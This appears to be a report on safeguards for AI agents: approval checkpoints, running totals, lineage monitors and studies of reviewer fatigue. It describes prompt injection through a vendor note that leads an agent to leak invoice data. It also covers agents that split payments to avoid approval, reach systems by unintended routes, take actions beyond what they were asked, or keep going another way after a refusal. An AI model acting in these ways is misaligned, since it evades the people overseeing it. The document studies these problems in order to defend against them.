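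Approval was automatic in most of the 105 cases, so it would be wrong to count them all as harms that attentive reviewers missed. The researchers argue that frequent, uninformative requests push users towards automatic approval. This is plausible, but we can't tell from public reports how many users switched approvals off for that reason and how many never wanted them.

Problems with the harness contributed to 218 reports, and the model's own errors contributed to 168. A single report can have several causes. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose recoverability was known, 40% involved data that could not be fully recovered, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% were easy to repair. These figures suggest that people shouldn't rely on recovery, even for files, which are often among the easiest things to copy.

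The 290 reports don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many agent sessions produced them. They don't give a miss rate for human review either, because the 105 failures of review might have come from ten thousand approval requests or from a hundred million. The collection also favours dramatic failures, since people are likely to post about losing a whole drive but usually have nothing to report after refusing a bad deletion.

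The reports can't be used to rank the products either. Claude Code appears in 97 of them and Cursor in 37, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The reports are better evidence of how safeguards fail than of how often they fail.

### Calls that never reach the checkpoint

Even a checkpoint that meets every requirement can stop only the calls that pass through it. In 77 of the 290 reports, a rule covered the harness's own file tools but not the shell, a tool that runs almost any command on the computer. An agent that couldn't open a file with the file tools could still open it through the shell. In 52 reports, the harness did check shell commands, but it checked them by their wording. Many different commands can have the same effect, so a list of forbidden commands is never complete.

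Sometimes people don't know a route exists. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems by routes nobody had meant to open. A checkpoint on the intended routes wouldn't have covered those actions. Companies can reduce this risk by blocking every connection they haven't specifically allowed, but they may still set up the block incorrectly.

Another option is to put the check where the effect happens. A bank that requires approval for a payment can enforce that rule however the request arrives. Railway's delay now works similarly, because it applies to deletions through both the dashboard and the API.

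Zhong and colleagues did the same for files with YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the user's data. It can ask the user before the agent opens a protected file, whichever command the agent uses. It also keeps the agent's changes separate until the user accepts them, and the agent can't accept them itself.

The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but YoloFS kept them on hold for the user to review. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without it, and needed fewer responses from the user. The results are encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own system and used only a few harmful tasks.

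YoloFS also controls only files. PocketOS's database was on Railway's servers, so YoloFS couldn't have held back the deletion. It could have helped only if a rule had covered the file containing the token and the user had refused to let the agent read it.

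## How can a forbidden result come from steps that each pass?

Even if every call goes through the checkpoint, a call can satisfy every rule and still complete something the user forbade. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing injected instructions, which lead it to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has little reason to refuse it.

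Hossain and colleagues call a violation "local" if it can be detected from the proposed call and its details alone, as when an agent tries to transfer a file to a prohibited recipient. Detecting a "cumulative" violation requires relating the call to earlier actions. Showing the reviewer the exact recipient will expose many local violations, but the reviewer can't learn where the contents of report.csv came from by looking at the email, however detailed the display is.

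Such violations can be deliberate, as when an agent splits a purchase because the whole amount would need approval. An outsider can also induce them, as in the auditor example. Others are unintended, as when a supplier sends a separate invoice for each delivery. A check shouldn't depend on knowing the reason, because the money or data leaves the company either way. The reason matters more to the reviewer, who can approve the supplier's separate invoices but should stop the run if the agent is following a stranger's instructions.

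### Small payments and a running total

The company in the earlier example lets its agent pay invoices of up to $500 without asking. If a cleaning firm charges $450 per visit and sends twelve invoices in one month, the agent pays all twelve, for a total of $5,400, without requesting approval. The agent would have had to ask before paying a single invoice for $5,400.

The company can add a second limit of $2,000 per supplier in any 30 days. Before each payment, the harness adds the proposed amount to what the supplier has already received in that period. Four payments total $1,800, and a fifth would bring the total to $2,250, so the harness holds the fifth and shows the reviewer that it is the fifth to the same firm in 30 days. The reviewer can then check whether the cleaners came that often.

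The harness has to include the proposed payment in the total. If it counted only earlier payments, the fifth would go through and the pause would come at the sixth, when the company had already spent $2,250. After an approval, the harness can reset the trigger so that it doesn't pause at every later invoice, but it should still show the reviewer the full amount for the month. If the total returned to zero after each approval, the next request would come at the tenth payment and again show $2,250, although that payment would bring the supplier's total for the month to $4,500.

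A running total doesn't stop the payments made before the pause. If the cleaning firm is a fraud, the company has already lost the first $1,800 by the time the reviewer hears about the payments. The second limit is therefore in effect the amount the company is willing to lose before a person checks.

### How the law treats splitting

People sometimes stay under a limit by dividing a transaction into smaller ones. US banks must report certain cash transactions to the government, and in 1986 Congress made it a crime to evade those reports by "structuring" transactions. The U.S. Code section *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* also covers attempts and assistance. It applies to transactions with "one or more" financial institutions, so structuring across several banks is still an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is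 also breaking another US law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

The offence depends on purpose. A shopkeeper who deposits each day's takings hasn't committed it merely because every deposit is small.

Federal purchasing has a similar rule. Agencies can use simplified procedures for purchases below a certain value, but the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* prohibits them from dividing a larger purchase to qualify. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) also prohibits dividing purchases to stay under the lower "micro-purchase" limit, which rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).

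The government is now rewriting the whole regulation. Interim texts have replaced each part while formal rules go through public comment, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*. FAR Overhaul's interim texts *Simplified Procedures for Noncommercial Acquisitions* and *Acquisition of Commercial Products and Commercial Services* both keep the ban on dividing purchases.

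These rules leave open what counts as one purchase. In *Split Purchases*, part of the US Army's rules for staff who buy with government cards, the answer depends on what the buyer knew. If a cardholder knows from the start that the total will exceed the limit, several smaller purchases count as a split, regardless of how many merchants or days they involve. Cardholders who share a supervisor can also commit a split together. But if a cardholder places a $6,000 order on Monday and the same customer unexpectedly requests another $5,000 purchase on Wednesday, the two orders aren't a split, because he didn't know about the second request when he placed the first order.

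A running total would count the Monday and Wednesday orders as $11,000 in either case. This is probably the better approach for a checkpoint, because the harness can't reliably tell what an agent knew or intended. A court has to establish purpose before it sends someone to prison, but a checkpoint only sends the orders to a person for review. If the explanation is innocent, the company loses a few minutes.

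EU payment law counts in much the same way. Article 16 of Regulation 2018/389 lets banks skip strong customer authentication for small online payments. The UK's copy of the article limits each payment to €30, and requires that the customer's previous payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. A page from the EBA gives the same amounts for the EU, and lists limits of €50 and €150 for contactless payments. The bank can apply these limits without judging why a customer is making many small payments.

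Because the limit applies to "previous" payments, the current payment can take the customer over it. If a customer makes payments of €30 each and the bank follows the wording literally, the fourth payment is exempt because the earlier three come to €90. The customer has spent €120 before the fifth payment triggers authentication. If the bank counts payments instead of money, the first six are exempt and the customer can spend €180 before authentication.

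Someone also has to decide which payments to add together. In the EBA's *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, a bank asks whether the limits apply to an account as a whole or separately to each person authorised to use it, and whether card payments and transfers count toward the same total. A company with several agents paying from one account faces the same choice. The planned EU payment reform should clarify how the low-value exemption applies, according to Zammit and Savona of the law firm WH Partners, and the EBA will have to update its technical standards.

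### Deleting a backup and then the original

A running total works when harm adds up across steps. Other combinations of steps are harmful because one step removes the protection that made another safe.

Suppose a company has a customer file and one backup. An agent deletes the backup to free up storage, which is harmless at that moment because anyone can make a new one from the original. Later, while tidying a folder, the agent deletes the original. The company could have recovered the file if the backup still existed, but now it has no copy left.

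| Step | Copies left | Label "recoverable" | Label "irreversible" | Check of the current state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backup | Original | Runs | Pauses | Runs |
| Delete the original | None | Runs | Pauses | Pauses |

Either fixed label is wrong for one of the two steps. If the company labels such deletions recoverable, the agent can destroy the file without asking. If it labels them irreversible, the reviewer also has to approve the deletion of every spare copy, and may be approving out of habit by the time the last copy comes up. The harness does better if it checks, just before each deletion, whether another usable copy will remain. It then pauses only at the second step, whichever copy the agent deletes first. The same call moves from class R1 to class R4 when the other copy disappears.

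The check has to confirm that the backup is recent, complete and stored outside whatever the call is about to delete, not just that a file called "backup" exists. PocketOS's snapshots, for example, were in the same volume as the database they were meant to protect. A backup that is incomplete or months out of date may also go unnoticed until someone needs it.

### Why some checks need a memory

The harness can count the copies of a file by checking the disk, but an invoice doesn't show how much the supplier has already received, and report.csv doesn't show that the agent built it from raw invoice rows. To enforce rules that depend on facts like these, the checking software needs a record of what happened earlier.

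A filter that checks only the current call must give the same answer to identical calls. But suppose the user's rule is that the agent may email outsiders only until it has read a confidential file. An email to a supplier is then acceptable before the agent reads the file and forbidden afterwards, even if the wording is identical. The filter can only allow the email both times or refuse it both times.

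For this rule, the monitor needs to store only whether the agent has read the confidential file. It starts in a state that permits outside emails and switches permanently to one that refuses them once the agent reads the file. To enforce the $2,000 limit, it has to store an amount for each supplier. To catch the auditor example, it has to record which files the agent used to make each new file.

Even a monitor that records every past action has no information about future ones. If two emails are harmless separately but reveal a secret together, the monitor can't detect the problem when the agent sends the first, so it can hold back only the second.

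Waghmare and Sufi tested a monitor that works much like the email example. Their session guard tracks whether the agent has read any data in the current session. Once the agent has, every call that could send data out needs approval, unless all the destinations are on a company-approved list.

They applied the guard and several other policies to 2,158 recorded runs by agents that all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About half of the runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and the rest from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The researchers worked out where each policy would have paused, without running the agents again. They kept counting pauses to the end of each recording, even though a real refusal might have changed what the agent did next.

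The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of these the researchers could link the success to a particular action. The guard would have paused before that action in all 29 runs, while a simpler policy that distinguished only between reading and writing would have paused in 18 of them. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard interrupted only slightly more often than the simpler policy, with 1,904 approval points compared with 1,895.

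However, all 11 of the extra catches depend on the guard treating a web page visit as a possible way for data to leave. This is reasonable, since the agent has to send a request to an outside server to open a page. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading instead, the guard caught 18 of the 29, the same number as the simpler policy.

Another comparison suggests that memory contributed very little. An earlier version of the scheme classed every web visit as R4, whatever the agent had read before. It also caught all 29 actions, with 1,911 approval points in the runs without an attack. The session guard avoided seven of those pauses, or less than 0.4%. In these recordings, nearly all the benefit seems to have come from recognising that a web visit can leak data. Memory might help more when agents browse a lot before they access anything confidential.

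The 29 out of 29 result also leaves out the 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to a single action, so it doesn't show that the guard would catch every attack. A pause stops an attack only if the reviewer refuses. In runs without an attack, the guard would have asked for approval about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 such runs in which the agent originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without any request.

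### Tracing a file to its sources

The session guard records that the agent has read something, but not how the agent used it. If the agent reads a confidential contract and then emails a supplier an unrelated price list, the guard still requires approval. Hossain and colleagues built a more selective monitor, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which tracks each file's lineage, the earlier data the agent used to make it.

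A recorder outside the model logs every call the agent makes, including its details and effects, and ignores the agent's own account of its work. When the agent writes a new file, the file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. Hossain and colleagues write this as

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

where z′ is the new file, z₁ to zₖ are the inputs the recorder saw, and L is the set of a file's ancestors. If report.csv comes from the raw invoice rows and a list of suppliers, its ancestors include the ancestors of both. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input in the ancestry even if the agent copied nothing from it.

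The monitor checks both whether a file came from the raw rows and how the agent produced it, because the user wanted the rows added up, not copied. Summary totals also come from the raw rows, so a monitor that blocked everything derived from them would block the file the user asked for.

Before an action with outside consequences, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and its history and compares it with the user's original instructions. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". "Unknown" means that the record is incomplete, for instance because the recorder did not capture where a file came from. A monitor limited to the first two answers would have to return one of them without enough information, and an unsupported "allowed" would look the same as a verified one.

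Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor on 120 points in simulated tasks where the next action would break the user's rules. It detected 107 of the violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 38 of 40 local violations (95.0%) and 69 of 80 cumulative ones (86.2%). If the harness also pauses on "unknown", only the seven missed violations (5.8%) get through. At 120 matching points where the action was acceptable, the monitor raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice.

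The researchers then removed parts of the monitor to test their importance. Without its record of earlier events, the monitor found only 16 of the 80 cumulative violations (20.0%). Without the links between files, it found 48 (60.0%). Without the ability to compare actions with the user's own instructions, it found 30 (37.5%), and its false alerts rose from five to 15. General warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for checking actions against the user's specific prohibitions.

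In a separate test, the monitor acted as a gate that blocked violations and unknowns without asking anyone. An agent based on Llama 3.1 8B carried out the forbidden action in 52 of 120 runs under attack (43.3%) with the gate off, and in six (5.0%) with it on. For an agent based on Qwen3-8B, the number fell from 58 to seven. With the gate on, each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

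The reductions are large, and the comparison is fair because both settings replayed the same actions up to the first critical point. But the 120 violations came from only 24 attack templates, with five variants of each. Both agents used small language models that were already old in 2026, and no run was longer than 15 actions.

The monitor also did worse under less favourable conditions. When the attacks were adapted to it, it found 60 of the 80 cumulative violations, and the Llama agent carried out 12 forbidden actions instead of six. When some events were missing from the record, it found 51. The gate still limited forbidden actions to eight in that case, but only by blocking so many unknowns that the agent finished 76.7% of its harmless runs. A company whose tools don't report everything they do could see a similar drop in the harmless work its agents complete.

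### Showing the reviewer the same facts in a different order

Hossain and colleagues also used the ledger to help people decide whether to approve a call. The approval screen quotes the user's original instructions and shows the exact call and the relevant history. A short statement above the buttons describes what the call would do in light of earlier steps. In the auditor example, the reviewer reads that the attachment contains data built from raw invoice rows and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instructions.

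The study had 80 unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media. Each used one of four approval screens to make 12 decisions (960 in total), six about harmful requests and six about harmless ones. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents or purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
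|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the call as well | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log in time order as well | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised by the ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

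With a plain prompt, people approved more than half of the harmful requests. With the ledger, this fell to about a quarter, a drop of 30.8 percentage points. Approvals of harmful requests fell by 37 and approvals of harmless ones by only seven, so reviewers weren't simply refusing more of everything.

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The chronological log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 points. The ledger contains exactly the same facts, so the remaining 8.3 points are the only evidence that organising them helps, and it is weak. After adjusting for differences in tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability under their model, runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the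 ledger may be no better than the log.

Decisions seem to be faster with the ledger than with the log. The median decision took about five seconds less, though still twice as long as with the plain prompt. Participants found the ledger and the log about equally demanding, and both considerably more demanding than the plain prompt.

The ledger didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, which is where one might most expect it to. People approved seven of 30 harmful requests with the log and seven of 30 with the ledger. The numbers are too small to be conclusive, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. A small diagram of the chain might work better.

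The study has other weaknesses. It had only 20 people per screen, and the researchers hadn't registered their analysis in advance. Half of the requests were harmful, so participants had good reason to stay alert, whereas a real reviewer might see one harmful request in a thousand. Participants also saw only correct statements. In real use, a confident sentence based on a faulty record could lead someone to approve an action they would have questioned with the plain prompt.

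### What each remedy still misses

A running total catches only what someone has thought to add up. A limit per supplier doesn't help if the agent orders the same goods from five suppliers, and a monthly limit doesn't help with a subscription that is cheap each month but expensive over several years. Under the Army's rules, a subscription counts at its yearly total if the buyer knows that total in advance. A company can use several totals at once, such as one per supplier, one per type of purchase and one for the whole budget, but each will add some pauses. Some harms also don't add up in any simple way, since two customer emails that contradict each other may be more of a problem than forty consistent ones.

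Lineage tracking also has the opposite weakness, which is that it can connect too much. If an agent reads a confidential file early in a long session, the recorder can't detect whether the model is still using it an hour later. A strict tracker would have to treat nearly everything the agent writes afterwards as derived from that file, so many harmless messages would need approval. The tests by Hossain and colleagues were too short to show how serious this problem becomes. Lineage also can't resolve an unclear instruction. If a supplier has sent only one invoice, its "summary total" is the same number as the raw row, and the monitor can't determine whether the user would mind the auditor seeing it.

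Another remedy is to have a person approve the whole plan before the agent starts, as Microsoft's Magentic-UI does. Its advantage over a running total is that the reviewer can object before the first payment is made. Someone who reads "pay the twelve cleaning invoices, $5,400 in total" can ask about the number of visits. They may also notice that a plan to free up storage deletes the backup in step 2 and the original in step 9.

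But the reviewer approves the plan before the agent has read the documents that might change its behaviour. In the auditor example, a plan to reconcile the invoices, write a report and send it to the auditor would have looked fine, and it would still have described the agent's actions accurately after the vendor's note misled it. Plans are also usually too vague to enforce, since an item like "clean up old files" could cover almost any deletion.

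A plan is more useful if the harness turns it into checkable limits. For the cleaning invoices, the limits could be at most twelve payments, to one account, for no more than $5,400. The harness then lets the agent proceed within those limits and pauses it if it goes beyond them. For actions that can't be reduced to such limits, the company still needs a checkpoint tied to the exact call. If the agent revises its plan, the new approval request should show what has changed, or the reviewer may assume it is the plan they already read.

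All of these remedies are harder to apply when several agents share the work. Suppose the company replaces its payment agent with three, each with its own limit of $2,000 per supplier. If the twelve cleaning invoices happen to be divided equally, each agent pays four, totaling $1,800, and the whole $5,400 goes out without a pause. This can happen without anyone planning it. The Army's treatment of cardholders under one supervisor suggests solving this by keeping one total for everyone who spends from the same budget.

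Checking against a shared total can still fail if two agents act at once. With $1,800 already spent, two agents might each propose a payment of $150. Each calculates that its own payment would bring the total to $1,950, but the company ends up spending $2,100. The harness can prevent this by reserving the amount in the shared record before it allows the payment. The same problem can occur with the backup. If one agent checks that the backup exists and deletes the original while another checks that the original exists and deletes the backup, both checks pass and the file is lost. The harness should allow only one of those deletions at a time and repeat the check before the next.

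The record of where data came from can also be lost when one agent passes the data to another. One agent may read the raw invoices and send a message to a second agent, which writes the email to the auditor. A session guard that starts afresh for each agent would treat the second agent as having read nothing. The record therefore has to be passed along with the message, which is feasible if the company sends all its agents' calls and messages through the same recorder.

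If the second agent belongs to another company, the first company's record ends when the message leaves, and its harness can't check what the other agent does with the invoices. The harness should apply the user's restriction to the handover, as it would to an email, because the handover is the last call it can hold.

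## Do people stop the harmful action when they are asked?

In the approval study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw only a short description of each action let 55% of the harmful requests through, even though reviewing was their only job. Someone using a coding agent also has their own work to finish, and the next request may arrive within seconds.

Approval fatigue is a likely result, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it among users of the company's coding agent. Similar problems predate AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite research from the early 2010s that found few phone users noticed or understood the permissions apps requested at installation, and that people accepted familiar-looking consent dialogs out of habit. How well browser warnings worked depended on their design. This history gave good reason to worry about agents, and there is now direct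 evidence about them.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) reports the largest experiment. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

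Of 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Auto mode, in which an automated reviewer rather than the user checks the agent's calls, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands and neither blocked 110. A person checking only the 116 commands that auto mode allowed would have caught six, or about 5%, raising the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. That person might do better than this, since they would have far fewer prompts to read.

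The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when each tester would see a dangerous command. If people who approve quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the fall would be due to which testers got that far, rather than to growing fatigue.

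Anthropic had an interest in the result, because in the same post it announces that auto mode will become the default for most individual users and argues that this is safer than asking them. The post doesn't list the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers refused routine commands. Someone who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would get the same score without noticing any danger, though this is unlikely because people refuse so few prompts in ordinary use.

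It isn't clear who the testers were. The post calls them "professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who can't read shell commands can't be expected to spot a dangerous one. Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI security, accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands.

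The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A tester who approves a command that wipes a disposable test machine may be careless, or may reasonably guess that nothing on the machine matters. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may be more careful than usual. Research on visual search suggests that stakes help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when some targets earned more than others, but how common a target was mattered more than its reward.

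The prompts were also frequent, which action-triggered checkpoints are meant to avoid, so the experiment is better evidence about approving routine commands all day than about approving eight irreversible calls in a thousand. But fatigue doesn't seem to be the whole problem, because people approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start. Fewer prompts might prevent the share of dangerous commands people stopped from falling from 17% to 5%, but they may not do much to raise it above 17%.

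### What users approve and what they reject

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use, and considers this a sign that many users click without reading. They may well do so, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to tell, because careful reviewers could also approve nearly everything. If one prompt in a thousand were harmful, a reviewer who refused all the harmful ones and no others would approve 99.9%.

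The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they are willing to say no to it. But a user can reject a plan just by knowing what they want, while refusing a command requires them to understand what it will do. Plans also tend to come before the work starts, when the user hasn't yet turned to something else.

The 39% figure suggests that people pay more attention to a request when their answer affects the quality of their own work. It doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans, because most rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

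The 97% figure covers only the prompts that users still allowed to appear, and many users have arranged to see fewer. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

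Anthropic has some evidence from people with their own work at stake. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant serious damage, such as deleting rows from a live database. 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained an action graded 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

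Flagged sessions aren't typical, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode. Some of the harmful actions may also have run without a prompt because a broad rule set by the user allowed them. The comparison therefore can't show how often people approve serious harm, but it provides no evidence that having something to lose makes manual approval reliable.

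### When people set the rules in advance

If people decide badly in the middle of a task, they might do better by deciding beforehand. Yan tested this in August 2026 with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions over one day around a trip. Eleven of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, were necessary for what the user had asked.

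The other seven were overreach. The assistant wanted to call the airport, buy travel insurance, buy a lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read the user's bank transactions, read their private messages, and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Yan compared three designs:

- **Case by case:** 34 people allowed or refused every action.
- **Automated review first:** A language model let eight necessary actions run, and 44 people decided on the other ten, which included all seven overreach actions.
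- **Standing rules:** 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories before the day began. The categories were spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions outside the categories ran automatically.

People with standing rules blocked about 40% of overreach, compared with 60% for case-by-case approval and 54% for automated review first. After adjusting for the particular actions and their order, Yan estimates that standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The adjusted gap between standing rules and automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

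Standing rules reduced the number of prompts per person from 18 to 10.9. People took an average of 129 seconds instead of 142, including the time spent writing the rules, but this difference could be due to chance.

The rules protected people so little because most of them only required the agent to ask first. Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", 16 to "never" and ten to "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. Both of the private-data actions were overreach, so a "never" rule there would have blocked them without affecting the trip, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. Participants couldn't have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, which is presumably why "ask" seemed safer.

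These participants allowed 67% of the overreach requests they saw, compared with 40% in the case-by-case group, which is harder to explain. Selection may explain some of the difference, because a person who objected to the assistant reading their messages could set "never" and wouldn't see that prompt. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes requests stopped by "never" rules. People who had written rules may have trusted the system to have already dealt with the bad requests, but the experiment didn't test this.

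People also changed their minds. Before the task, participants said whether they would want an assistant to do certain things without being asked, such as reading their messages. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the same kind of overreach, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. People in all three groups still reported feeling similarly in control, so a company can't rely on users' impressions to judge whether a checkpoint works.

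Overreach isn't always harmful. In the case-by-case group, 30 of 34 people approved the call to the airport, and many might have been glad of it. Excluding that call raises the group's blocking rate from 60% to 68%. The participants also had no real money or data at risk. Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later, without random assignment, but this doesn't seem to have caused the result. Among the people Yan assigned at random, the gap between the groups was 25 points, though only 16 of them had standing rules.

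### What developers say they do

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey, in which 107 people answered questions about how they handle permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher.

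The interviews suggest that, besides fatigue, reviewers may have what they see as good reasons to approve requests without reading them. One developer often approves requests without much thought because of a rush to finish something. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to be faster.

About 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these self-reports are accurate, people should make better decisions when checkpoints are limited to such requests than when they are prompted about every action.

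These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. People often overestimate how careful they are, and the survey relied on volunteers, who may have had stronger views on permissions than most developers. But the answers could also be sincere, because people can only look more closely at a dangerous request if they notice that it is dangerous, and someone skimming the fortieth prompt of the day may not. A checkpoint that appears only before deletions and shows what the agent is about to delete would make the danger easier to notice.

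Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. This complicates Yan's proposal that software could learn from a user's answers and suggest a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to a particular person. A user who approved the earlier messages out of habit may confirm the rule out of habit too, and then they won't get another chance to refuse.

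A refusal doesn't always stop the agent. One developer who was interviewed refused several requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and continued in another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Since experiments count a refusal as a success, they may overstate how much harm reviewers prevent.

### Could rarity explain the results?

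The share of harmful requests that people caught varies widely between these experiments. So does the share of requests that were harmful.

| Reviewers | Harmful share of requests | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ledger | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, case by case | 39% | 60% |
| Yan, automated review first | 70% | 54% |
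| Yan, requests sent back by "ask" rules | 52% | 33% |
| Anthropic, early in the session | One per session | About 17% |
| Anthropic, after 50 or more prompts | Under 2% | About 5% |

In visual search tasks, such as looking for a knife in an X-ray of a suitcase, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30%, 40% or higher only because targets became less common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too.

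The usual explanation is that people need more evidence before they report a target they don't expect, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. They can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before.

A rough calculation can test whether this effect is large enough to explain Anthropic's result. Suppose reviewers' impressions of how dangerous requests are follow a normal distribution, and reviewers refuse a request when their impression is above a threshold. A rise in misses from 10% to 30% means that the threshold rose by 0.76 standard deviations, and a rise to 40% means it rose by 1.03. With the short description, reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues caught 45% of harmful requests. If their threshold rose by the same amounts, they would catch between 12% and 19%, a range that includes Anthropic's 13.6%.

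This is an inference from separate studies, and the close match may be a coincidence. Applied to the 60% in Yan's case-by-case group, the same shift predicts a catch rate of 22% to 30%, which is clearly too high. The people, tasks and requests also differed in many ways. A "clearly dangerous" command should be easier to recognise than an unwanted $12 insurance policy, so the calculation may understate how much there is to explain.

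Yan's experiment doesn't show the low-prevalence effect either. The group with the highest share of overreaching requests, 70%, caught a slightly smaller proportion of them than the group with 39%. However, overreach was common in all three groups, and the effect concerns much rarer targets. Hossain and colleagues recommend that future studies vary the share of overreaching requests.

The results from early in Anthropic's sessions are a more serious problem for the explanation. Testers who had seen only a few prompts had had little chance to learn that dangerous ones were rare, but they still missed about 83% of the dangerous prompts. They may have already expected danger to be rare because nearly every prompt in their daily work is harmless.

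Anthropic's testers may also have been focused on finishing their coding task, while participants in the other two experiments only had to judge requests. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how compromised agents deceive their users, suggests that people who delegate a task start asking whether it is done instead of whether it is safe. This seems to explain the early misses at least as well as rarity does, and it would apply even to a developer who sees only one prompt a day.

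Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, in which people missed rare targets more often only if they were told after each answer whether it was right. In some tasks without feedback, people became more willing to report a rare target. Permission prompts rarely give such direct feedback. A reviewer who approves a routine command and sees nothing go wrong may take that as confirmation that the approval was right, but nobody has tested whether this has the same effect as direct feedback.

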